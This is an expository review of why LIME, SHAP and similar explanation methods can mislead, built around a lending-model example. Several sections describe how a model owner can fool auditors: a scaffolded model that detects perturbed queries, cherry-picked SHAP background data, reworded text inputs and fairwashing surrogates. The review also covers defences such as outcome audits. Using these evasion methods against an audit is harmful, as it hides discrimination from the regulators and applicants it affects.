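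A case on the outer sphere can be explained with a ball around the case and a linear rule inside the ball. A tiny ball contains only a patch of the outer sphere, where "approve" is always right. A bigger ball also includes parts of the other spheres, and the rule's flat boundary can't match their curves. In $d$ dimensions, every such explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most $3^{1-d}$.

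The limit on local mass is loose in two dimensions, at 1/3, but it falls to about 1 in 20,000 in ten dimensions and about 1 in 1.2 billion in twenty. Out of a million past applicants, an explanation with a loss below 1/6 would describe at most about 51 in ten dimensions. In twenty, it would almost certainly describe nobody but the applicant whose decision is being explained.

The theorem covers any method that gives a linear rule within a ball, however it chooses the ball and the slopes. It does not strictly cover LIME, which sorts feature values into bins and does not specify the region where its explanation applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend the point to LIME by analogy, mainly for images. People tend to judge an image explanation by whether the highlighted patches look sensible, but the linear rule behind it would probably fail on almost any other photograph.

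The example is also deliberately hard, with gaps between the spheres that depend on the number of dimensions. A credit model that is nearly linear over a wide range of applicants could have explanations with low loss and large mass. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for linear explanations, but it doesn't show how local a real credit model's explanations are.

### A postcode rule for the young

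Even an excellent local explanation can fail to describe the whole model. Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at a default risk of 0.2, then adds 0.5 for two or more missed payments and 0.3 for applicants who are under 25 and live in the north of the city. The lender refuses anyone above 0.4. If a tenth of applicants are under 25, a fifth live in the north, and age, postcode and payment record are unrelated, the postcode rule affects 2% of applicants. A regulator would want to know about that rule if the north is where a minority group lives.

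One refused applicant is 45, lives in the north and has missed two payments. The best possible explanation for her covers the region "aged 25 or over" and uses a rule based only on missed payments. Its local loss is zero and its local mass is 0.9, far better than what is possible with any of the three spheres. It correctly implies that moving house would not have helped her.

Suppose a lender's model uses postcode only for applicants under 25. An explanation built only from the model's outputs for applicants aged 25 or over cannot reveal that rule. A competitor's model with no postcode rule, but otherwise identical, would produce the same explanations for these older applicants, however many were examined. A careful reader who is told which ages an explanation covers can at least ask about younger applicants, but one who sees only a zero beside "postcode" may conclude that the model never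 uses it.

LIME's default settings produce a different error, because LIME also samples outside that region. It varies age at random, so some of the altered copies of the 45-year-old are under 25. Suppose the data have ten columns, LIME puts age into quartile bins, and a tenth of the altered copies are under 25. Apart from sampling noise and the slight effect of the ridge penalty, the coefficient on "lives in the north" is then 0.3 times the weighted share of copies under 25.

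| Applicant living in the north | Real effect of the postcode on her score | LIME's postcode coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 45 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Aged 22 | 0.3 | 0.032 |

LIME gives both women almost the same coefficient for a northern postcode, close to 0.03, which is the average effect over applicants of all ages. The postcode actually has no effect for the older applicant, and its effect for the younger one is nine times what LIME reports. The older applicant's explanation therefore gives some sign of the rule, but a coefficient of 0.03 could equally mean a slight effect on everybody or a large effect on a few.

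### Pooling many explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME because they did not expect anyone to judge a whole model from one explanation. It chooses a small set of cases to show the user with their explanations, and aims to represent the model without repetition. It treats the choice as a submodular optimization problem, in which each new explanation adds less the more it overlaps with those already in the set.

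Reading a handful of explanations should work well for finding widespread faults. It would probably expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", for example, because the word was so common in its data.

A fault is harder to find when it affects fewer applicants. If 10% of applicants are under 25, a reviewer who reads 20 explanations chosen at random has a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance of seeing none from that group. If the postcode rule applied to only 1% of applicants, the chance of missing them all would be 82%. Choosing explanations for variety should work better than choosing at random, but only if the affected applicants' explanations look different. With default LIME, the 22-year-old's postcode coefficient is nearly the same as the 45-year-old's, so including her explanation would reveal almost nothing about the postcode rule. Averaging the coefficients over every applicant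 would still give about 0.03.

Pooling therefore depends on the quality of the individual explanations. If the 22-year-old's explanation showed the true effect of 0.3, one such case in the set would be enough to alert a reviewer. A reviewer who suspects that the model treats young people differently can ask for their cases directly, which is more reliable than hoping the selection includes them.

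### What Anchors gains by stating its coverage

The same three researchers introduced Anchors in 2018. This method explains a decision with a set of conditions under which the model nearly always decides the same way, and it measures how widely those conditions apply. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the probability that a random case meets the conditions, and precision as the probability that a case meeting them gets the same decision as the case being explained. In the terms used above, coverage is the local mass, and precision is one minus the local loss.

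Suppose 80% of all applicants have fewer than two missed payments, and the lender approves a different 45-year-old from the north who has none. One possible anchor is "fewer than two missed payments", with coverage 0.80 and precision 0.98. From these figures the reader can see how many people the rule describes and how often it fails, which LIME's bar chart does not show.

But the 2% of exceptions are exactly the young northerners whom the postcode rule rejects, and a reader who accepts 98% precision will never look at them. To reach 100% precision, the anchor would need another condition. Since this applicant lives in the north herself, that condition would have to be about age, such as "aged 25 or over", which would suggest that the model treats younger applicants differently.

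Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors useful and checkable for tabular data with few columns. For images, however, Anchors pastes parts of the picture onto other pictures and measures coverage over these composites, which don't look like real photographs. Such an anchor covers an extremely small share of real images.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

In the postcode example, LIME dilutes an effect that is strong for a few people. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They trained a random forest on the two-crescents data and used the LIME package to explain three cases that were far apart. The forest's decision boundary ran in a different direction near each case, but LIME's three linear boundaries had similar slopes, which followed the overall shape of the data.

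They then measured how well LIME's surrogate separated the model's two classes in a small ball around each case, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average on a dataset of credit-card defaults was 0.67 with the default kernel width and 0.70 with a narrower width tuned for that dataset. Across four real datasets, narrowing the kernel never raised the average by more than 0.03, and on one dataset the average fell slightly.

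Their own method reached 0.85 on the credit data. It first finds the nearest point at which the model's decision flips, then samples around that point instead of around the case. The explanation therefore describes the closest part of the decision boundary, which is arguably more useful to someone who wants to know what would have turned a refusal into an approval. The evidence is limited to experiments on random forests, but those experiments test LIME itself.

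Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) add in *ABLE* that a surrogate can agree with the model on every nearby case and still be uninformative. If the lender refuses everyone who resembles the applicant, many different lines will classify all of those people correctly. Their method generates pairs of points on either side of the model's boundary and fits the surrogate to the pairs. It had higher fidelity than LIME and three of its variants in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and neural network.

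However, no neighbourhood is best for every purpose. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model around the case and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. They also prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the closest simple rule.

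In the lender's model, even the best linear rule based on missed payments, being under 25 and living in the north is wrong by 0.075 for at least one applicant. This error is the distance in the theorem, using absolute error. The rule that was perfect for older applicants is wrong by 0.3 for young northerners, well above that minimum.

The theorem does not limit explanations of a linear model, because the distance is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. It also does not show that the neighbourhood where an explanation fails is large or contains realistic cases. It covers the form of LIME that keeps each feature or sets it to zero. It applies less closely to the package's default for tabular data, where the surrogate is fitted to binned features while the model uses raw values such as dollar amounts. Han and colleagues don't count that as true function approximation.

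In their experiments on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, they altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, methods based on the model's slopes performed best. An evaluator can therefore influence which method ranks highest by choosing the test.

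### The impossibility theorem and its scope

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result about fewer methods, those that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives coefficients that add up to the model's score for the case minus its average score. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result too broadly, as a limit on every feature-attribution method.

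A model with one input shows how completeness can mislead. Suppose an applicant's predicted risk is 0.5 and rises with her debt, the only input. Completeness requires the coefficient for debt to equal her predicted risk minus the average, so it is +0.2 if the average is 0.3 and -0.2 if the average is 0.7. Two models can therefore make identical predictions for everyone with similar debt, yet have coefficients with opposite signs because their predictions differ for people with very different debts.

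The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a reader looks only at the coefficients and tries to decide whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the score depends on the feature near the case at all. If the model comes from a flexible family, such as neural networks of moderate size, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Tossing a coin and ignoring the explanation would do as well. These guarantees cover every model in the family, so the theorem does not rule out better results on the models people actually train.

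Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but no better on images. Their version of LIME sampled 100 points close to the case and used no bins, so its successes are better evidence about a tightly local LIME than about the package's default settings.

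They suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such cases more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. It assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Two queries would be enough to reveal the postcode rule, one for a 22-year-old in the north and one for the same person elsewhere, but only if somebody thought to test that case.

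Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation adds to what a reader already knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than the models consistent with the decision alone. By that standard, the model's slopes at a case are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is smooth, because a tiny wiggle at the case can produce any slope without changing the rest of the model. SHAP and Anchors are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. The analysis treats LIME only as an approximation to the slopes, which is a poor description of LIME with its default settings, so the results don't carry over to it directly.

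They propose two ways to make explanations informative. The developer can disclose that the model is simple or that its output changes only gradually as the inputs change, or can guarantee that an explanation holds for a stated range of cases, not just one. The lender in the postcode example could truthfully say that its explanation holds for everyone aged 25 or over. A regulator would then know which applicants to ask about next.

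## How a biased model can be built to look fair

A regulator who asks how a model treats young applicants wants its output for young people who might apply. LIME and KernelSHAP mostly query the model on made-up records. A lender could therefore build a model that recognises these records and applies a different rule to them. The explanation would then describe that rule instead of the one the lender uses for real applicants.

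### Why perturbed points look artificial

LIME and KernelSHAP both alter features independently, so LIME can produce a record of a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives a similar example for KernelSHAP, which can pair a large house with a low price from elsewhere in the data.

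Related columns make the problem worse. The Communities and Crime dataset describes American communities in about 100 columns, including the white share of each population, the Asian share and so on. These shares must add up to 100%, but altering each one separately can produce a town that is 80% white and 60% Asian.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that splicing records together like this makes sense only if the features are independent of one another. Otherwise many of the inputs are off-distribution, and the model's output for them is extrapolation, as Sarpong and Commey note. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds that changes in these outputs may not reflect real changes in how likely an outcome is. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional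 Shapley Values* (2023), a model could even be right about every real case and still get a highly misleading explanation, because the explanation also depends on the model's output for inputs that are not real cases.

Frye and colleagues measured how spliced records, which combine values from different records, affect explanations of models that were not built to deceive. They used a task where they knew the right explanation. They generated sets of 10,000 records, each with 20 noisy readings of a hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five readings pointed to the opposite value. The model flagged these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation would rank those five readings highest. Shapley values that relied on spliced records got this wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest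 noise level. Splicing had created records whose readings disagreed, so the calculation was full of artificial outliers.

### A model with two rules

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner could exploit this weakness on purpose. Their result amounts to a short argument:

1. Perturbed points differ enough from real cases for a classifier to tell them apart.
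2. A model can apply one rule to real cases and another to perturbed points.
3. The explanation depends almost entirely on the model's output on perturbed points.
4. The explanation can therefore describe a rule that the model never applies to a real person.

They supported the first step by reducing the columns to two dimensions and plotting real records together with LIME's perturbed points. The two groups were visibly separate. A classifier that uses all the columns has even more information for telling them apart.

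A scaffolded model combines a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector that sorts incoming records. In symbols,

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{biased}}(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as a real case} \\ f_{\text{harmless}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compare this to the "dieselgate" scandal, in which cars ran software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

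Suppose a lender's model refuses every real applicant who lives in the north of the city, but on records that look artificial it refuses anyone with missed payments, a yes-or-no field. A regulator runs LIME on an applicant from the north who has missed payments. With ten columns and the default settings, her own record carries only about 0.04% of the total weight, and perturbed points carry the rest. If the model detects artificial records well, LIME gives missed payments a coefficient close to 1 and the postcode a coefficient close to 0.

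The usual quality checks would not help the regulator detect the bias. Rerunning LIME would give nearly the same coefficients. R² on the perturbed points would be close to 1, because a linear surrogate can exactly reproduce a rule based on one yes-or-no feature. The local loss on real cases would be much higher, but LIME doesn't report it.

A regulator can detect the deception when the two rules disagree about the applicant herself. If she lives in the north and has no missed payments, the model refuses her but LIME's surrogate predicts approval, so comparing the two outputs reveals the conflict.

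KernelSHAP hides that conflict because its coefficients have to add up to the model's actual score. If the detector recognises every perturbed point, the Shapley formula spreads the discrepancy equally over all the features. Suppose a score of 1 means refusal, half of all applicants live in the north, and half have missed payments. For the northern applicant with a clean record, the coefficient on missed payments is then -0.4, and each of the other nine features gets 0.1. The postcode decided her case, but it has the same coefficient as eight features that neither rule uses.

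### The experiments

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets. COMPAS covers about 6,000 criminal defendants in Florida and the risk scores that courts used to predict reoffending. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Communities and Crime covers about 2,000 communities and their rates of violent crime.

The biased rule for each dataset uses only one sensitive feature. On COMPAS, the rule classifies African American defendants as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. On German Credit, it classifies men as good customers and women as bad ones. On Communities and Crime, it predicts high crime wherever the white share of the population is below a cutoff.

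The harmless rule uses a decoy, a feature chosen to look innocent. For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, the researchers tried both one and two decoys, each an added column of random zeros and ones. For German Credit, the decoy was the loan payment as a percentage of the applicant's income.

When LIME and KernelSHAP explained the biased rules on their own, both correctly identified the sensitive feature as the most important. When LIME explained the scaffolded models with one decoy, it ranked the decoy first in 100% of held-out cases on two of the datasets and in 91% on the third. In one case that Slack and colleagues describe, the coefficient on race was -0.42 for the biased rule and 0.0 for the scaffolded model.

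The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule on every real case, but those built to fool KernelSHAP did so on only 75%, 80% and 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset. The detector sometimes mistakes a real person for a perturbed point, and the model then applies the harmless rule to that person. The owner therefore has to give up some of the bias to hide the rest from KernelSHAP. If the harmless rule is random, it agrees with the biased rule half the time, so a 75% match would mean that about half of the real cases went to the harmless rule.

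### How accurate the detector has to be

The attack works only if the detector can tell real records from artificial ones. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis of detector accuracy on COMPAS. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are artificial with the share of artificial records that the detector flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

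LIME was hard to fool until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.7 to 0.75. Above that, the attack's success rose sharply, and LIME was easy to fool above 0.8. KernelSHAP began to fail at a lower F1 score, about 0.45 to 0.5, but it failed gradually, and the attack could fool it completely only when the detector was highly accurate.

A simple calculation helps explain the sharp change for LIME. If the detector mistakes a share $r$ of the perturbed points for real cases, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the features, the surrogate averages the two rules in the same proportion:

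$$\text{coefficient on the sensitive feature} \approx r, \qquad \text{coefficient on the decoy} \approx 1 - r$$

The two features swap ranks when $r$ passes one half. If researchers record only the top-ranked feature, the attack seems to switch suddenly from failure to success, although the coefficients change steadily. At $r = 0.3$, LIME would rank the decoy first, but race would still have a coefficient of 0.3, and a reviewer who looked at the whole chart could hardly miss it.

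In practice, LIME's points were so easy to recognise that $r$ was tiny. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, found that a detector's average accuracy over real and perturbed records was 99% on all three datasets when LIME generated the perturbed records. When KernelSHAP generated them, it was 71% on German Credit, 82% on COMPAS and 85% on Communities and Crime.

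KernelSHAP's weighting probably explains much of the difference. Many of the points it gives the most weight differ from a real record in only one or two columns, so they are harder to tell from real records than LIME's points are.

### What the replications found

At least four groups have repeated the attack. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja report the most detailed results. They also tested IME, a slower method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, without fitting a surrogate. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack kept the sensitive feature out of first place.

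| Dataset | Decoys | LIME | KernelSHAP | IME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 1 | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 90% | 67% | 6% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100% | 82% | 93% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 100% | 79% | 44% |
| German Credit | 1 | 100% | 90% | 33% |

LIME failed almost completely. The attack often worked on KernelSHAP too, but an auditor could detect it by reading several explanations. With one decoy on COMPAS, KernelSHAP still ranked race first for 43% of defendants, so an auditor who read a handful of explanations would see that something was wrong. Even on German Credit, where the attack succeeded 90% of the time, an auditor who read 20 randomly chosen explanations would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that ranked gender first. As Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja observe, a few explanations that escape the deception are enough to raise suspicion. A defendant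 or applicant who sees only their own explanation cannot check it against others.

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) reports that LIME never ranked the sensitive feature first on any of the three datasets. But race was among the top three features for 43% of COMPAS defendants and among the top five for 71%. If the decoy always came first and the other eight features in the paper's version of the dataset fell in random order, those figures would be 25% and 50%, so LIME may have picked up some trace of race. On Communities and Crime, the white share of the population reached the top ten of 100 features in 9% of cases, as expected by chance. High ranks are also weak evidence here, because a feature can rank third with a coefficient near zero.

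Carmichael and Scheirer instead measured how well an explanation's ranking correlated with the features that actually decided real cases. The attack lowered this correlation in every experiment. For LIME on COMPAS, it fell from 0.31 to 0.23 with one decoy and to 0.10 with two. For KernelSHAP on Communities and Crime, the explanations reflected the true rule poorly even before the attack, with a correlation of 0.08 that fell only to 0.07. The scaffolded models matched the biased rule on at least 99% of real cases when the target was LIME, and on 83% to 99% when it was KernelSHAP. Even the lowest figure is better for the attacker than the 75% in the original experiments.

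Chauhan and colleagues describe their results as "near identical" to the original ones. Theirs is the least independent of the four replications, since it used mostly the original code and only the COMPAS data. (They went on to propose a defence that combines LIME's coefficients with SHAP's.)

These papers leave little doubt that the attack works on these datasets. They offer much less evidence about the models that lenders or courts use, because all four groups kept the original datasets and rules that depend on only one sensitive feature. A lender with such a rule would ignore everything it knows about whether people repay. A more realistic biased model would mix legitimate features with a sensitive one, and these experiments did not test how well scaffolding hides that kind of bias.

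The version of LIME also matters. Saito and colleagues, like Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, describe LIME as adding normally distributed noise to each feature, which resembles the package with its binning turned off. With the default binning, the detector's task might be somewhat harder because each value is plausible by itself, though the combinations of values often are not.

### When perturbed points look real

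If a detector can't distinguish perturbed points from real cases, the model applies its biased rule to both, and the sensitive feature should reappear in the explanation. Saito and colleagues tested this with a detector trained on LIME's ordinary points. When LIME instead used more realistic points from a trained generative model, race ranked first in more than 99% of explanations on COMPAS, but the same change had little effect on Communities and Crime.

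The gap between real and perturbed points also depends on the data. With a few yes-or-no columns and many thousands of people, almost every combination of values occurs in the data, so altering columns independently produces few impossible records. The attack gets easier when there are more columns and when they are more closely related. Lenders' data often have many closely related columns. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the records behind decisions about individuals typically contain dozens or hundreds of features.

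### What the auditor can inspect

The attack also assumes that the auditor can query the model but can't look inside it. Saito and colleagues justify this by saying that the owner wants to protect intellectual property. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the auditor sees only the model's final decisions, not the probabilities behind them. They also assume that the owner doesn't know when the audit will happen or which explanation method the auditor will use.

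Under these conditions, a scaffolded model has an advantage over cruder frauds because the lender doesn't need to know when an inspection will happen. The detector examines each record as it arrives. A lender that knew the date could connect the auditor to a different model, and a lender that ran LIME itself would have easier ways to shape the result, so neither would need a scaffolded model.

An auditor who could read a scaffolded model's code would find two rules and a detector that chooses between them, which would be hard to explain innocently. But a model can behave similarly without a visible switch. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but sex now had a Shapley value of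 zero when they calculated it from spliced records.

This is possible because other columns can reveal a person's sex. Census records list some people as husbands or wives, for example. If a formula $\tilde\Psi$ recovers sex, $x_1$, from the remaining columns, the owner can replace any model $f$ with

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_n) = f\big(\tilde\Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n),\, x_2, \dots, x_n\big)$$

The new model makes the same decision about every real person but never reads the column for sex, so altering that column changes nothing.

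The zero could be correct if using a feature means reading its column. Frye and colleagues consider it misleading because the two networks treat men and women almost identically. They prefer to compute Shapley values by filling in hidden features with values that fit the rest of the record, which gives similar explanations for both networks. The drawback for some purposes is that a feature can then receive credit for information that the model gets from other columns. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of Shapley value are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. A bank accused of discrimination would probably favour the kind that gives the zero, and its accuser would probably favour the kind that Frye and colleagues prefer.

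Bordt and colleagues argue that such conflicts of interest matter more than any particular attack. They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When a developer is looking for faults, or a company is working with doctors on a tool for detecting skin cancer, nobody gains from a scaffolded model. But a bank that expects refused applicants to use its explanations against it has no incentive to reveal how its model really works.

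### Checking the decisions instead

A scaffolded model has to keep applying the biased rule to real people, or its owner gains nothing. An outcome audit compares a model's actual decisions across groups, so it would expose the models in these experiments without using explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that where an auditor could test explanations, it would usually be better to test the decisions directly.

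One common measure of fairness is the demographic parity ratio, the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. Equal approval rates give a ratio of 1. The biased rule on German Credit approves every man and no woman, so its ratio is 0. The scaffolded model built to fool LIME makes the same decisions. A list of the decisions for ten men and ten women would be enough to show the pattern.

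The models built to fool KernelSHAP are less blatantly biased because they depart from the biased rule in some real cases. If those departures are equally common in both groups, a model that matches the rule 75% of the time approves 75% of the favoured group and 25% of the other, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.33. At a 91% match, the ratio is 0.10. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that a more cautious owner, who applies the biased rule only when the detector is very sure that a case is real, applies it to fewer people. The bias is then harder to find partly because there is less of it.

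A dishonest owner can fool an auditor who changes one feature of a record and reruns the model more easily than one who audits outcomes, because the altered record might not look real. The risk is small if the change is plausible. About half of the COMPAS defendants are African American, so a record with only the race changed will often resemble some other defendant's. A change that produces a strange combination could trigger the harmless rule. An outcome audit avoids this risk because it uses decisions the model has already made about real people, but the auditor needs a complete and truthful list of those decisions, along with each person's race or gender.

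Outcome audits catch these models easily because their biased rules are extreme. The lender that refused young applicants from the north of the city would be harder to catch. If 20% of all applicants have two or more missed payments, it refuses 28% of applicants in the north and 20% elsewhere. The ratio of approval rates is 0.9, and a lender with no postcode rule could easily have the same gap because of differences in income or debt. An auditor would also need roughly 450 decisions from each area to have an 80% chance of finding the gap statistically significant. Splitting the decisions by age as well as area would reveal the rule, since the lender refuses every applicant under 25 in the north but only 20% of those under 25 elsewhere.

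## Other ways to manipulate an explanation

Suppose an outcome audit finds that a lender refuses more applicants in the north of the city than elsewhere. The lender can reply that northern applicants have more debt, and offer explanations of its model as evidence. It would have to rebuild the model to fake that evidence with scaffolding, but it can manipulate explanations in other ways without changing the model. It can change the data that the explanation uses for comparison, the wording of the case, the surrogate or the stated reason. It can also pick the most convenient of several honest explanations.

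Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, call the party that supplies explanations the provider. They list three motives for manipulation: avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and increasing profit. The provider doesn't always own the model and so may be unable to change it.

### Choosing the comparison data

SHAP explains a score by comparing the case with background data, so the result depends on which records that data contains. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a company can exploit this. In their scenario, an auditor already knows that the model favours one group. The company replies that the model doesn't use the sensitive feature and that the gap comes from other, acceptable features. To test this, the auditor averages Shapley values over many pairs of people,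 one from each group. The averages add up to the gap:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim B}[f(z)]$$

Here $F$ is the disadvantaged group, $B$ is the favoured group and $\Phi_i$ is the part of the gap that SHAP attributes to feature $i$. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of records from each group, and it can choose which members of the favoured group to include.

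The postcode rule shows how much this choice can matter. It adds 0.3 to the default risk of northern applicants under 25. A tenth of applicants in every area are under 25, so the rule raises the average risk in the north by 0.03. When two people differ in both age and postcode, SHAP splits the rule's effect between the two features.

| Northern applicant | Comparison record from elsewhere | Share of random pairs | Credit to postcode | Credit to age |
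| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | Under 25 | 1% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Under 25 | 25 or over | 9% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 25 or over | Under 25 | 9% | 0.15 | -0.15 |
| 25 or over | 25 or over | 81% | 0 | 0 |

With random pairs, postcode gets the whole gap of 0.03 and age gets nothing. If the lender leaves everyone under 25 out of the comparison records, the gap is still 0.03, but postcode and age get 0.015 each. The scores in the sample also look normal, because age has no effect on scores outside the north. An auditor who saw only those scores would have no sign that anything was missing.

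Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models, with samples of 200 records. They used COMPAS, a census dataset called Adult Income, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and Communities and Crime. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's credit by about 90% on COMPAS and the marketing data, and by about 50% on the other two. In one example from the census data, an attack moved gender from the most negative value to sixth place. Repeatedly drawing random samples and keeping the most favourable one worked less well.

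The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the fraud, partly because the attack discards any selection of records that those tests would catch too often. The auditor could also compare only the model's outputs for the selected records with its outputs for the full dataset, not the records themselves. An auditor with access to all the records could avoid the problem by drawing a fresh sample.

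These results concern SHAP averages over groups, and Laberge and colleagues did not test LIME. But the LIME package takes its bins and their frequencies from whatever training data the user supplies. If the lender supplied data with nobody under 25, the 45-year-old's postcode coefficient would fall from 0.029 to zero, removing the only hint of the rule from her explanation.

### Rewording the case

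When the input is text, its writer can influence the explanation. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, searched for wording changes that would reorder LIME's list of important words without changing the model's prediction. They replaced only a few words, kept the meaning close to the original and avoided replacing the words at the top of LIME's list.

In one example, a model read a patient's description of symptoms and predicted peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" left the prediction unchanged but moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

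LIME's lists also vary between runs on identical text, so Burger and colleagues measured that variation first. The table shows the share of top words that stayed in the top group, averaged over three language models.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Size of top group | Kept when the text is unchanged | Kept after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews | 230 | 5 | 83% | 73% |
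| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 3 | 83% | 71% |
| Sentences about gender | 11 | 2 | 90% | 73% |

The attack's average effect was much smaller than the joint-pain example suggests. In movie reviews, an average of about 4.1 of the top five words stayed in the top five after an ordinary rerun, compared with 3.7 after the attack. The attack had more effect on the words' ranks, roughly doubling how far they moved in the reviews. Some documents were much easier to manipulate than others, which matters because an attacker can choose the document.

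An explanation that changes can still be accurate. Burger and colleagues required the predicted label to stay the same, but the model's probability could change, and the model might rely on different words after the edit. In a test on hate speech, they replaced "think" with "thinking", which already appeared elsewhere in the post, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in the explanation. LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so deleting "thinking" now removed two words from the text and may have had a larger effect on the model.

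The attack could still mislead a moderator who uses the highlighted words to decide whether a post breaks the rules. The attacker has to run LIME many times, and for movie reviews and the RoBERTa language model, the search averaged more than nine minutes per document. The experiments used the ELI5 package's version of LIME, with fewer perturbed points than the default, so the exact figures may not apply to the original package.

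Researchers had earlier found a similar weakness in explanations of image models. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) showed that small changes to the input could change the explanation. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues changed explanations by altering pictures in ways people could barely see. According to Goethals and colleagues, these alterations drastically changed the map of important pixels but left the model's output the same. The attacked methods relied on the model's gradients, so the results are not direct evidence about LIME.

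Goethals and colleagues expect such changes to be easier to notice in tables of data than in images. With LIME's default settings for tabular data, a small change would also have no effect beyond sampling noise unless it moved a value into another bin.

### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

LIME fits its surrogate to imitate the model as closely as possible. A dishonest provider could instead look for a surrogate that imitates the model reasonably well and also looks fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fairwashing* with rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules. "Fairwashing" is now the usual word for explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair.

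They trained random forests on the census data and on ProPublica's records of criminal defendants in Florida. They then generated many rule lists, using a search that rewarded agreement with the model and penalized length and unfairness. They measured unfairness as the difference in the rate of favourable predictions between two groups. They kept the lists with at most half the model's unfairness and chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

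| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the chosen rule list | Agreement with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 91% |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 75% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance placed gender second for the census model and last for the rule list. For the ProPublica data, it placed race fifth for the model and thirteenth for the rule list.

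The ProPublica rule list disagrees with the model on a quarter of the defendants, which should make an auditor suspicious. The census result is harder to dismiss, and a lender with a narrower form of bias could produce an explanation that matches its model even more closely. In the postcode example, the one-rule explanation "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments" agrees with the model for 98.4% of applicants. They differ only on young northerners with good payment records. The model refuses 28% of northern applicants and 20% of others, while the rule refuses 20% of both. A surrogate with very high fidelity can therefore hide the entire gap.

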